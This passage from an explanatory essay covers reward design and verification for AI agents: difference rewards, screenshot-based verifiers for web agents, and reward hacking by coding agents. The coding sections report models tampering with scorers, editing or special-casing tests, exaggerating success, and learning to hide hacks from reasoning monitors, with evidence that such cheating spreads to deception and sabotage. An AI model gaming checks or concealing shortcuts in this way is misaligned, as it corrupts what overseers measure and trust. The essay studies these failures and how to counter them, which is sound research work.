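Lei and colleagues intend this only as practice before training on real tasks, and it works well for that. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3, practice on random targets before ordinary training raised success on household tasks from 86.13% to 92.00%, and in ScienceWorld from 49.63% to 55.50%. The practice also required extra computing, so these comparisons don't show that the targets themselves were responsible. A fairer experiment gave two models the same number of practice steps before training on household tasks, one on random ScienceWorld targets and the other on ScienceWorld's own tasks. They then scored 89.44%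 and 86.87% respectively on the household tasks. Random targets can evidently teach an agent how its environment works, though they contain no information about which states people want.

### Changes the agent did not cause

A before-and-after comparison gives the agent credit and blame for everything that happened in between. This does little harm in StateForge, where every attempt runs on its own copy of the database, which nobody else is using. In a company, other people are working at the same time, so the agent would also get credit and blame for their changes.

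Suppose an agent makes two of three target changes and nothing else, which should earn it 0.67. If a colleague makes the third change meanwhile, the agent earns 1. If the colleague also opens an unrelated ticket with four fields, the agent earns 3/7, or 0.43. The agent did the same work in all three cases. American analysts had the same trouble with the Scud hunt in 1991.

The state before the agent acted is therefore the wrong baseline. A better one is the state that would have existed at the end if the agent had done nothing. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed a reward on this principle for teams of agents. If G(z) is the team's result when the agents behave as in record z, agent i receives

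D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where z₋ᵢ is the same record without agent i's contribution. They named it the "wonderful life utility" after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Others usually call it a difference reward.

A hypothetical team of four support agents fixes 12 faults in a day. Without agent A the team would have fixed 9, without B 12, without C 7 and without D 14, so their difference rewards are 3, 0, 5 and −2. B repeats repairs that others would have made anyway, and D keeps restarting a server while its colleagues are using it. A shared reward would give each agent 12. The difference rewards add up to 6 rather than 12 because they are not shares of the total. If either of two agents would have fixed a fault, neither gets credit for it.

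In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) prove that an agent can't increase this reward by making the team's result worse. The second term is the team's result without the agent, which the agent's actions can't affect, so any action that raises the agent's reward raises the team's result by the same amount. For example, if B moves to a fault that nobody else would have reached, the team's result rises from 12 to 13, the result without B stays at 12, and B's reward rises from 0 to 1.

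Rewarding each agent for its own success does not have this property, as Wolpert and Tumer show with a road network. Six drivers are travelling from one town to another, and every road gets slower as more of them use it. With two separate routes and three drivers on each, every journey takes 83 units of time. The authorities then build a short link between the routes. Each driver looks for the fastest journey, and they settle with two on each old route and two on a new route through the link. Every journey now takes 92 units.

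None of them has a reason to change, since a driver who left the link for an old route would pay 93. But the switch would cut the total for all six drivers from 552 to 524, because one of the two congested roads at the ends of the link would carry three drivers instead of four. The difference reward includes this benefit. If this driver stayed at home, the other five would pay 399 between them, so the driver adds 153 to the total by using the link and only 125 by using the old route.

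### A bar with too many customers

A shared reward also keeps each agent aligned with the team, but it is hard to learn from in a large team. With 168 agents, each agent's reward varies mostly because of what the other 167 do. Subtracting the result the team would have got without that agent removes most of this variation.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested this in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), using a version of a well-known puzzle about a crowded bar. Every week, each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to go out. A night with x customers is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest with six customers and close to zero when the bar is packed. The researchers gave the agents one of three rewards and compared the whole week's value after 2,000 weeks of a typical run.

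| Reward for each agent | Value of the week |
|---|---|
| An equal share of its own night's value | 3.25 |
| The value of the whole week | 6.01 |
| The difference reward | 13.05 |

With equal shares, the agents spread themselves evenly, about 24 to a night, and overcrowded every night. Each agent still received a positive reward of about 0.02, whereas its difference reward would have been about −0.06, because its night would have been better without it. Agents trained with the difference reward ended up with six customers on each of six nights and the other 132 all on the seventh. Those 132 received almost exactly zero, and would have received less by moving to a night that already had six customers. The result was excellent by the researchers' measure of the week but terrible for most of the customers, because a difference reward trains agents toward whatever team goal the designer chose.

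Agents with the shared reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. When only one night had any value, they took five times as long.

The designer also has to know what an agent affects. Wolpert and Tumer calculated the result without an agent by deleting its contribution from the record and leaving the rest unchanged, so nobody had to run the system again. Suppose one agent's diagnosis leads two others to repair a server. If the designer deletes only the diagnosis, the record still contains a repaired server, and the agent that found the fault earns nothing. To credit that agent, the designer has to delete the repairs too. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a version of the bar problem in which some agents had to follow others, and a poor guess about who affected whom led to poor results. Its remedy was to correct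 the guess while the system was running.

### Teams of language models

Language models can rerun a job instead of editing the record. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. A "Thinker" writes out some reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and answers. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the score the Solver gets alone. The Thinker therefore earns nothing for helping with a problem the Solver could already do, and loses points if it misleads the Solver. The Solver can't be rewarded this way, because without it there is no answer.

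The difference reward raised accuracy on the MATH500 test set by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for four models. On AMC23, a much smaller test, three of the models gained 10 points or more and the fourth lost 12.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the difference reward needed extra computation, so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to removing an agent altogether because its teammates then find a blank where they would normally read a message, which may confuse them in ways unrelated to the message's quality. This distortion is the same for every message the agent might have sent, so it doesn't change which one looks best, but it can make comparisons between agents unfair. Chen and colleagues instead replace one message with others that the same agent could plausibly have written,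 let the rest of the team finish each time, and compare the results. With four reruns per message, their ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough ranking based on 16 reruns. For a model trained to predict the value of messages, the correlation was 0.29.

In training, their method beat a method that gives every message in a run the same score by 8.28 points on MATH500, averaged over five runs. This is much stronger evidence than Li and colleagues' single runs, although it covers only a team of two.

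Few others have tried this. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other method meeting its criteria that estimated the effect of single messages in this way, and it notes that the computation required grows with the number of messages. *COSAC* (2026) estimates each agent's contribution in a team of four small models and found the clearest benefit when success depended on the agents agreeing, though it used only ten science questions. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies the idea to gathering information. In the study's game, an agent can pay to find out a safety fact that helps only a teammate. The proposed method credits the agent when the fact changes the result, not for how often it asks.

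Other researchers have decided that crediting each agent separately is not worth the effort. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward. *s³* (2026) does the same, and compares each team of agents with other teams working on the same problem. This baseline accounts for the problem's difficulty but not for which members of a team did the work.

Rerunning gives the right answer only if the designer can restore everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues can do this because their agents read only recorded text. A company cannot repeat a day of customer support without its agent, but it could randomly split its tickets equally between the agent and its staff, then compare how many faults come back. Over a few thousand tickets, this would give a fairly good estimate of the agent's average effect, but it would not show which of the agent's repairs were responsible.

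## The Universal Verifier: scoring execution and result separately

StateForge can compare databases because its software creates them. When an agent books a hotel on a live website, the hotel company holds the records, and the designer usually has only screenshots of the pages the agent saw. The Universal Verifier grades runs from such screenshots. Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that hosts web browsers for AI agents, published it in April 2026 in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues). The verifier gives each run a process score for how well the agent carried out the task and an outcome score for whether the user got the result. In tests, it rarely marked a failed run as successful, but it marked about a third of successful runs as failed. The tests did not include agents trained to earn high scores from it.

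### Grading a run

The verifier sends a series of questions to a language model that can read images. Before showing the model the agent's run, it asks for a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some points, based only on the user's request. This is because a model that writes and scores a rubric in one step tends to choose criteria that fit what the agent did.

Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their progress to better rubrics. In one task, a user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required ticket details and web links, which the user hadn't requested, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With those criteria removed, the same run scored 5 out of 6. The new rubrics also penalize each mistake only once. In another task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and look up his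 net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, and lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

The model next rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. Older judges put many screenshots into one prompt. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this lowers accuracy even when the decisive screenshot is among them. The Universal Verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots, which take precedence. In one run, the second scoring revealed that the agent had reported a 6.2% improvement after opening a page that gave 2.8%.

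The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available. Criteria that turn out not to apply, such as reporting the price of a seat on a flight that does not exist, are left out of both numbers. The verifier also checks for side effects, since no rubric can list everything an agent might do wrong. For example, one agent was asked to compare delivery times for a car part but also put the part in the shopping cart. A side effect like this lowers the process score somewhat and almost always means the agent fails on outcome.

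The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It can differ widely from the process score. In one task, a user asked what a window seat would cost on an AirAsia flight. The agent earned full points for searching and finding flights but only 1 of 4 for reporting the cost, which was all the user wanted. Its process score was still 10/13, or 0.77.

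### The login wall

Suppose an agent has to put a product in a shopping cart. It finds the right product, but the site requires a login and the agent has no account, so it tells the user about the problem. The verifier gives the agent full marks for process but fails it on outcome.

Rosset and colleagues count the wall as an uncontrollable failure, along with sold-out products and closed businesses. Only controllable failures lower the process score. These include choosing the wrong product, inventing facts and giving up after one failed attempt. An uncontrollable failure resembles ALSSA's case of a well-performed task that the adversary counters.

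The process score is therefore close to a measure of performance (MOP), and the outcome score is closer to a measure of effectiveness (MOE). MOPs are usually easy to confirm, but judging whether an agent's steps were reasonable is harder than judging its result. Human graders in the tests agreed less on process than on outcome. The outcome score also has no baseline and ignores anything that happens after the run, so a restaurant booking counts as a success even if the restaurant loses it an hour later. An agent that stops before a payment it has no permission to make can succeed on both scores, although the user does not yet have the product.

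If only process counts, an agent that reaches the login wall loses nothing by reporting it and stopping, even if another shop sells the same product. Scoring only the outcome gives the agent a reason to get past the wall by any means. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier verifier that penalised agents for stopping at a customer-details page, even when they could continue only by inventing personal information. They changed the rule so that stopping there counts as success.

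### Agreement with people

Microsoft's experts graded 140 runs of Fara-7B, the company's small web agent, and outside annotators managed by Browserbase graded another 106. The table compares three judges' outcome verdicts with these human grades. A false positive is a failed run that the judge marks as successful, and a false negative is a successful run that it marks as failed. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

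| Judge | Runs | False positives | False negatives | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 140 | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebJudge | 140 | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier | 140 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |
| WebVoyager's judge | 106 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebJudge | 106 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| Universal Verifier | 106 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

A better underlying model does not explain the difference. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on the same model as the Universal Verifier, its false positive rate on the 140 runs fell to 10%, but its false negative rate rose to 44%. When scoring process, the Universal Verifier had 4% false positives and 24% false negatives on the first set, and 20% and 29% on the second.

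Both sets of outcome figures somewhat overstate the verifier's accuracy. Its developers had used the 140 runs to refine it, so the 8% false positive rate from the other set is probably a better guide than the 1% from those runs. The annotators first graded the 106 runs without seeing the verifier's verdict, then could revise their grades after reading its reasoning. The table uses the revised grades. Of the 34 changes to outcome grades, 33 moved towards the verifier's verdict. Against the original grades, the verifier missed 62% of successes and its kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two annotators working independently. The claim that it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore depends on the revised grades.

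Some revisions were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's pick as the cheapest used Porsche, then learned from the verifier's reasoning that the same results included a cheaper one. The true miss rate on this set is probably between the two figures, but the sample is small. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs were successes after revision, so the 31% is based on five or six missed runs.

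### Rescoring three benchmarks

Rosset and colleagues also used the verifier to rescore runs from three web benchmarks, each of which has its own judge.

| Benchmark and agent | Benchmark's own judge | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
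| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

On WebTailBench, GPT-5 executed 63.5% of tasks well but achieved the user's goal in only 39.9%. Websites that blocked the agent account for part of this gap, but not necessarily all of it. In the human tests, a process score of 0.8 counts as a success, so a run can pass on process even if its final answer is wrong.

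These figures treat the verifier as the reference, so its own errors are in them. With the error rates from the 140 runs, which also came from WebTailBench, it would credit 68% of real successes and 1% of failures. If s is the true share of successes, then

0.68s + 0.01(1 − s) = 0.399,

which gives s ≈ 0.58. The same calculation for process gives about 0.83. GPT-5 may therefore have done much better than the table suggests on both scores, while the gap between them stays at about 25 points. This assumes that the verifier makes errors on GPT-5's runs at the same rates as on Fara-7B's, which nobody measured in these tests.

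### What each error would do in training

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and succeeds in 200. With the error rates from the 140 runs, the Universal Verifier would reward 136 successes and 8 failures. WebVoyager's judge would reward 152 successes and 360 failures, so training would mostly reinforce failed runs. Even a low false positive rate matters when failures are common. At the 8% false positive rate from the second set, the Universal Verifier would reward 138 successes and 64 failures, so nearly a third of the rewarded runs would be failures.

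*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) treats false positives as more harmful than false negatives, because false positives reinforce wrong behaviour while false negatives mainly make rewards rarer and learning slower. That holds if the false negatives are random, but if they follow a pattern, training also steers the agent away from methods that work. At one stage, the Universal Verifier kept failing agents that had correctly stopped before paying for a booking but had not repeated the booking details in their final message. An agent trained on those verdicts would have learned to write longer messages.

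Sumyk and Kosovan correct for known error rates by replacing each reward with

(reward − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

With a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 32%, a credited run gets a reward of about 1.48 and a rejected one about −0.01, so the average reward matches the true success rate. In experiments, agents trained on corrected rewards succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often than agents trained on raw rewards. But the correction can't stop an agent from exploiting the judge, because a credited run still gets a higher reward than a rejected one, whether or not it deserved the credit. The correction also has no effect in versions of GRPO that rescale the rewards in each group to a standard average and spread.

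### Training agents on a judge's verdicts

A verifier's error rate on ordinary runs may not hold once training rewards the agent for finding the verifier's mistakes. Rosset and colleagues did not train an agent on their verifier's scores, but in *building verifiers for computer use agents*, Browserbase offers the verifier to developers for generating rewards.

Awadallah and colleagues came closest to such a test. They used the verifier to select runs by a stronger agent on live websites, keeping those with a process score of at least 0.8, and trained the Fara-1.5 models to imitate them. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against 34.1% for the older Fara-7B. WebJudge graded that benchmark, so the gain does not depend on the Universal Verifier's errors, but much else in the training had also changed. Imitation also tests a verifier less severely than reinforcement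 learning does, because the model copies a fixed set of runs and does not search for new ways to raise its score. Where the researchers controlled the website, they compared its database before and after each run, which gave less noisy labels.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on live websites, with simpler judges that give one verdict per run. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a small agent's average success on three benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 68.4%. A much smaller judge trained to copy GPT-4.1's verdicts worked just as well. With a similar small judge that lacked this training, the agent's rewards rose higher but its success on a separate benchmark fell. Another obstacle to using the Universal Verifier this way is the number of model calls. A typical training run in *OpenWebRL* needed 43,200 verdicts, and the Universal Verifier made 65 calls to grade one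 typical agent run of 47 screenshots. At that rate, training would take about 2.8 million calls, though shorter agent runs need fewer.

Wan and colleagues measured how far judges and facts drifted apart. They trained agents on desktop tasks where a program could check the result by fixed rules, and recorded both the judge's verdict and the rule check for every training run. These are their averages for the model Qwen3-VL-8B, with the gains in percentage points:

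| Reward during training | Gain according to the reward | Gain according to the rules | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 16.0 | 16.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge at first credited 7.4 points fewer runs than the rules did, but ended up crediting 17.7 points more. Its initial strictness did not prevent this, which is a reason for caution about the Universal Verifier's low false positive rate. OS-Themis stayed strict throughout, but the agent learned little from it.

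The rules also make mistakes. On another set of about 1,000 runs, a judge and the rules disagreed 71 times, and a person who did not know which verdict was which sided with the judge in 48 of them. Errors that rare are unlikely to explain the 25-point difference for CUAJudge. More encouragingly, across two models and three kinds of task, agents trained with SeekJudge did 3.3 points better on new tasks than agents trained with the rule check, even though the rules graded those new tasks.

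Better judging can't recover evidence that no screenshot contains, such as the contents of a saved file. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets a judge send a second program into the application after the agent has finished, to open the file or search the slides. Even so, judges not trained for this task, up to GPT-5.4, matched the true result in only 68 to 70% of runs. A small judge trained to choose its checks reached 74%, and using that judge to provide the reward raised agents' success by 3.2 points. Inspecting the application also gives an agent fewer chances to be judged successful by controlling what appears on the screen.

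On a live shopping site, a designer has neither a rule check nor access to the database. People could still grade a random sample of runs throughout training, without seeing the verifier's verdicts. If the agent's success rate rose much faster in the verifier's grades than in the human grades, the agent would probably be learning to exploit the verifier.

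## Coding agents: passing tests and producing working software

Microsoft's verifier has to judge a web agent from screenshots, but a designer can check a coding agent's program by running it. Programmers have long written automatic tests for this purpose, and AI companies reward agents for passing them. Passing is a fairly good measure of effect as long as the programmer wants the program to work. But agents trained to pass tests sometimes write code that passes without doing the job, and even their genuine solutions are often not good enough for a software project to accept. In two 2026 studies, AI greatly increased the amount of code that programmers produced, but finished software increased much less and its use did not increase.

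### What a test can check

A unit test is a short program that runs another program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct answer. Suppose the company in the earlier example wants code that sends each fault report to the right support team. A programmer writes ten tests, each with a sample report and the team that should receive it. A coding agent earns 1 point if all ten pass and 0 otherwise. Running the tests before the agent starts gives a baseline, and the agent may solve the problem in any way. This reward is much closer to a measure of effectiveness than a reward for lines of code would be.

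But the ten reports represent thousands that employees have not written yet. Code that lists the ten reports and their answers passes every test and is useless for any other report. A programmer who needs working software has no reason to write such code, but an agent whose reward depends only on the tests earns as much from the list as from a real solution, and the list may be easier to write. The agent can also earn the same reward by changing the tests or interfering with the program that scores them.

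Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, with tests based on the fixes people made. OpenAI notes that such tests may check for one specific change instead of accepting any good solution. An agent could then fix the bug and receive no reward, like the StateForge agent that books an equally good meeting room.

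### Agents that satisfy the tests without doing the job

The evaluation group METR tests AI models on difficult programming and research tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores by tampering with the scoring program or finding the answer the program used for comparison. In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. It retrieved the answer the scorer had already computed and disabled part of the timing, so its program appeared almost infinitely fast.

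The rate of cheating varied widely between sets of tasks. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set. On a smaller set, RE-Bench, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. In RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea of cheating and made cheating easier. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the surrounding software was different, so METR could not say how much each factor contributed.

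A misunderstanding of the task does not explain all of this cheating. After o3 had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, but they were far from enough to stop the cheating. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs without them, in 80% when told "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when asked to use only the methods that the task's designer intended. With 20 runs per instruction, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, which is too few to show that the last instruction made matters worse.

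METR's scores did not feed back into o3's training, so the model gained nothing by cheating. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded.

Such counts depend on somebody deciding which solutions are cheats. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making ordinary coding tasks impossible, altering the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The agents were told to follow the instructions if the two conflicted, so they could pass only by breaking that rule.

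On tasks adapted from SWE-bench with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. When the tests also contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the time. On shorter, self-contained problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned a special answer.

Instructions had much more effect here than in METR's experiment. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest wording, which told it to pass all the tests, and 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the longer tasks, the strictest wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Agents could not succeed honestly in either set, so these rates overstate how often they cheat on tasks they can solve.

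*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects later evidence. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known fix rather than working one out. A copied fix may work just as well, but the score no longer shows whether the agent could repair a bug that nobody has fixed, and a reward based on that score would train the agent to search for answers. The research group Transluce found severe cases of agents exaggerating their success or evading oversight in nearly 2% of transcripts from real coding sessions.

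Whether more capable models cheat more is unclear. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero reports that more capable models cheated less on a different benchmark, SpecBench. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In 2025, METR had advised evaluators to look harder for less obvious cheating if the obvious kind disappeared.

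Cheating on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its production models. According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that when it cheats it is following instructions rather than learning to defy them. This is meant to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour, but it does not make the tests harder to cheat. Rogero adds that researchers do not fully understand why the method works and have found gaps in it.

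### What maintainers would accept

An agent can also pass the tests without cheating and still produce code that a project's maintainers would reject. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which the maintainers review before deciding whether to merge it into the main version. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI models, without telling them who or what wrote each one. It counted any solution that failed the tests as rejected.

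METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some disagreement about the AI's work was ordinary variation between reviewers. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and a test of one function does not check whether the next programmer will be able to understand it.

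This gap in the measure would exist even if no agent ever cheated, though it is partly a result of how METR ran the comparison. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a pull request after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

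METR's earlier comparison had used 18 much larger tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers. Maintainers are better judges because they have to maintain the code they accept, but they don't have time to provide a reward for every training run. There was little evidence that the tests rejected good work. Maintainers looked at solutions that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a valid one for only one problem. For these projects, the tests were too lenient much more often than too strict.

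### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR found that o3 often described its cheating quite openly in that reasoning. Because the reasoning is a useful indicator of cheating, a designer might be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put this kind of pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

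If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The count of hacking words fell much further, probably because the model also used fewer of them when it did mention a hack. Anyone tracking only that count would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

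The reason is that the model could avoid the penalty in two ways, and only one of them cost it anything. Suppose a passing solution earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. A designer who deducts 0.5 for a mentioned shortcut has set up these average rewards:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
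| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

Raising the penalty to 2 points makes the open shortcut score worse than honest work, but the silent shortcut still scores 1.0. Like Bernard Fall's tax rolls, the written reasoning had been a good indicator because no reward depended on it. Once the reasoning affected the reward, training changed what the model wrote without removing the shortcut's advantage.

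This was one small run and not part of any model Google released. But in a similar run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. METR had warned in June 2025 that punishing detected cheating might teach models to cheat in ways a monitor misses.

### Twice as many pull requests

Companies face a similar choice when they judge programmers who use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study used company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

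| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase in output. He and colleagues compared how output changed when developers started using AI tools with how it changed over the same months for developers whose use stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data cannot show whether it came from AI tools that everyone shared or from something else. The 1.5-fold estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

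The developers do not seem to have cheated the target in the obvious way, by splitting one change into several pull requests. Pull requests became larger, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. The developers also did not meet the target mainly by working longer. The extra pull requests contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes than earlier ones.

These checks are good evidence against splitting, but they do not show that the code was worth having. AI tools can write long code where short code would do, so larger changes may contain no more useful work. More bug fixes are an improvement if they repair old faults, but not if they repair faults in the new code, and He and colleagues did not have the records to tell which. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that quality did not drop suddenly,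 though that figure would not reflect faults nobody had noticed.

A merged pull request used to mean that a colleague had read the code and usually agreed to it. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company filled the gap with automated review. By 2026, the share of pull requests that people commented on had fallen by about half. A merge was therefore weaker evidence of a change's quality than it had been in 2024, although the company still counted merges in the same way.

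Human reviewers are commenting less on code elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests that used AI, and 46% as many on the others. The decline in both groups suggests that reviewers had less time overall, though unrecorded AI use may account for some of it.

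### From code to users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the chain further, with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compares developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from exactly a year earlier, because many people in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from line autocompletion to agents that work alone.

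| Measure | Change after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Measures rose less the closer they were to something a customer could use. A manager who counted lines of code would conclude that AI had transformed the work, but releases rose by only 30%.

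Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. If code X and human effort H start at 1 and have equal weight, the standard formula gives an output of

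(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights on code and human effort are just for illustration, but they show why a huge increase in code can produce only a small increase in finished software.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure. A team that publishes a new version every month could put three times as many features into each one without changing the count, so the 30% may understate what users received.

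Use of the software is a better guide, and by that measure the gain disappears. Demirer and colleagues examined four places where people get applications, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications increased overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of them. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, says that downloads and user reviews did not rise correspondingly. A growing share of the new applications failed to reach a modest audience.

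The new applications may be poor, or users may need more time to find them; the study cannot show which. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which can save a lot of work without being downloaded. Its result for developers is stronger than its result for app stores, because it has a comparison group for developers but only a trend over time for the stores. Neither study measured whether the software made anyone's work easier.

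### Countermeasures from defence analysis

*Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022), published by the American research organisation CNA, advises military analysts on how to stop people from manipulating measures and uses the body count as one example. It recommends measures of effectiveness (MOEs) over measures of performance (MOPs) wherever possible, because MOEs are harder to manipulate. Tests fit this advice, but coding agents still manipulate them. Several of the paper's other recommendations also apply to training.

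Analysts should use data that the measured organisation did not produce. For a coding agent, this means it must not be able to edit the tests used to score it. Zhong and colleagues tried making the tests read-only and discarding any changes before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code that recognised a test and returned a special answer. METR's examples suggest also keeping the scoring program and its answers where the agent's code cannot reach them.

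Stumborg and colleagues also suggest collecting data secretly or after the activity is over. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. The fall in cheating does not show that the agents became less willing to cheat, because even an agent willing to cheat is unlikely to pass an absurd test it has never seen. A designer could show the agent some tests and reward it on others. That would defeat the list of ten fault reports, but not code that attacks the scoring program. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during an evaluation by METR, submitted code designed to reveal a hidden set of tests.

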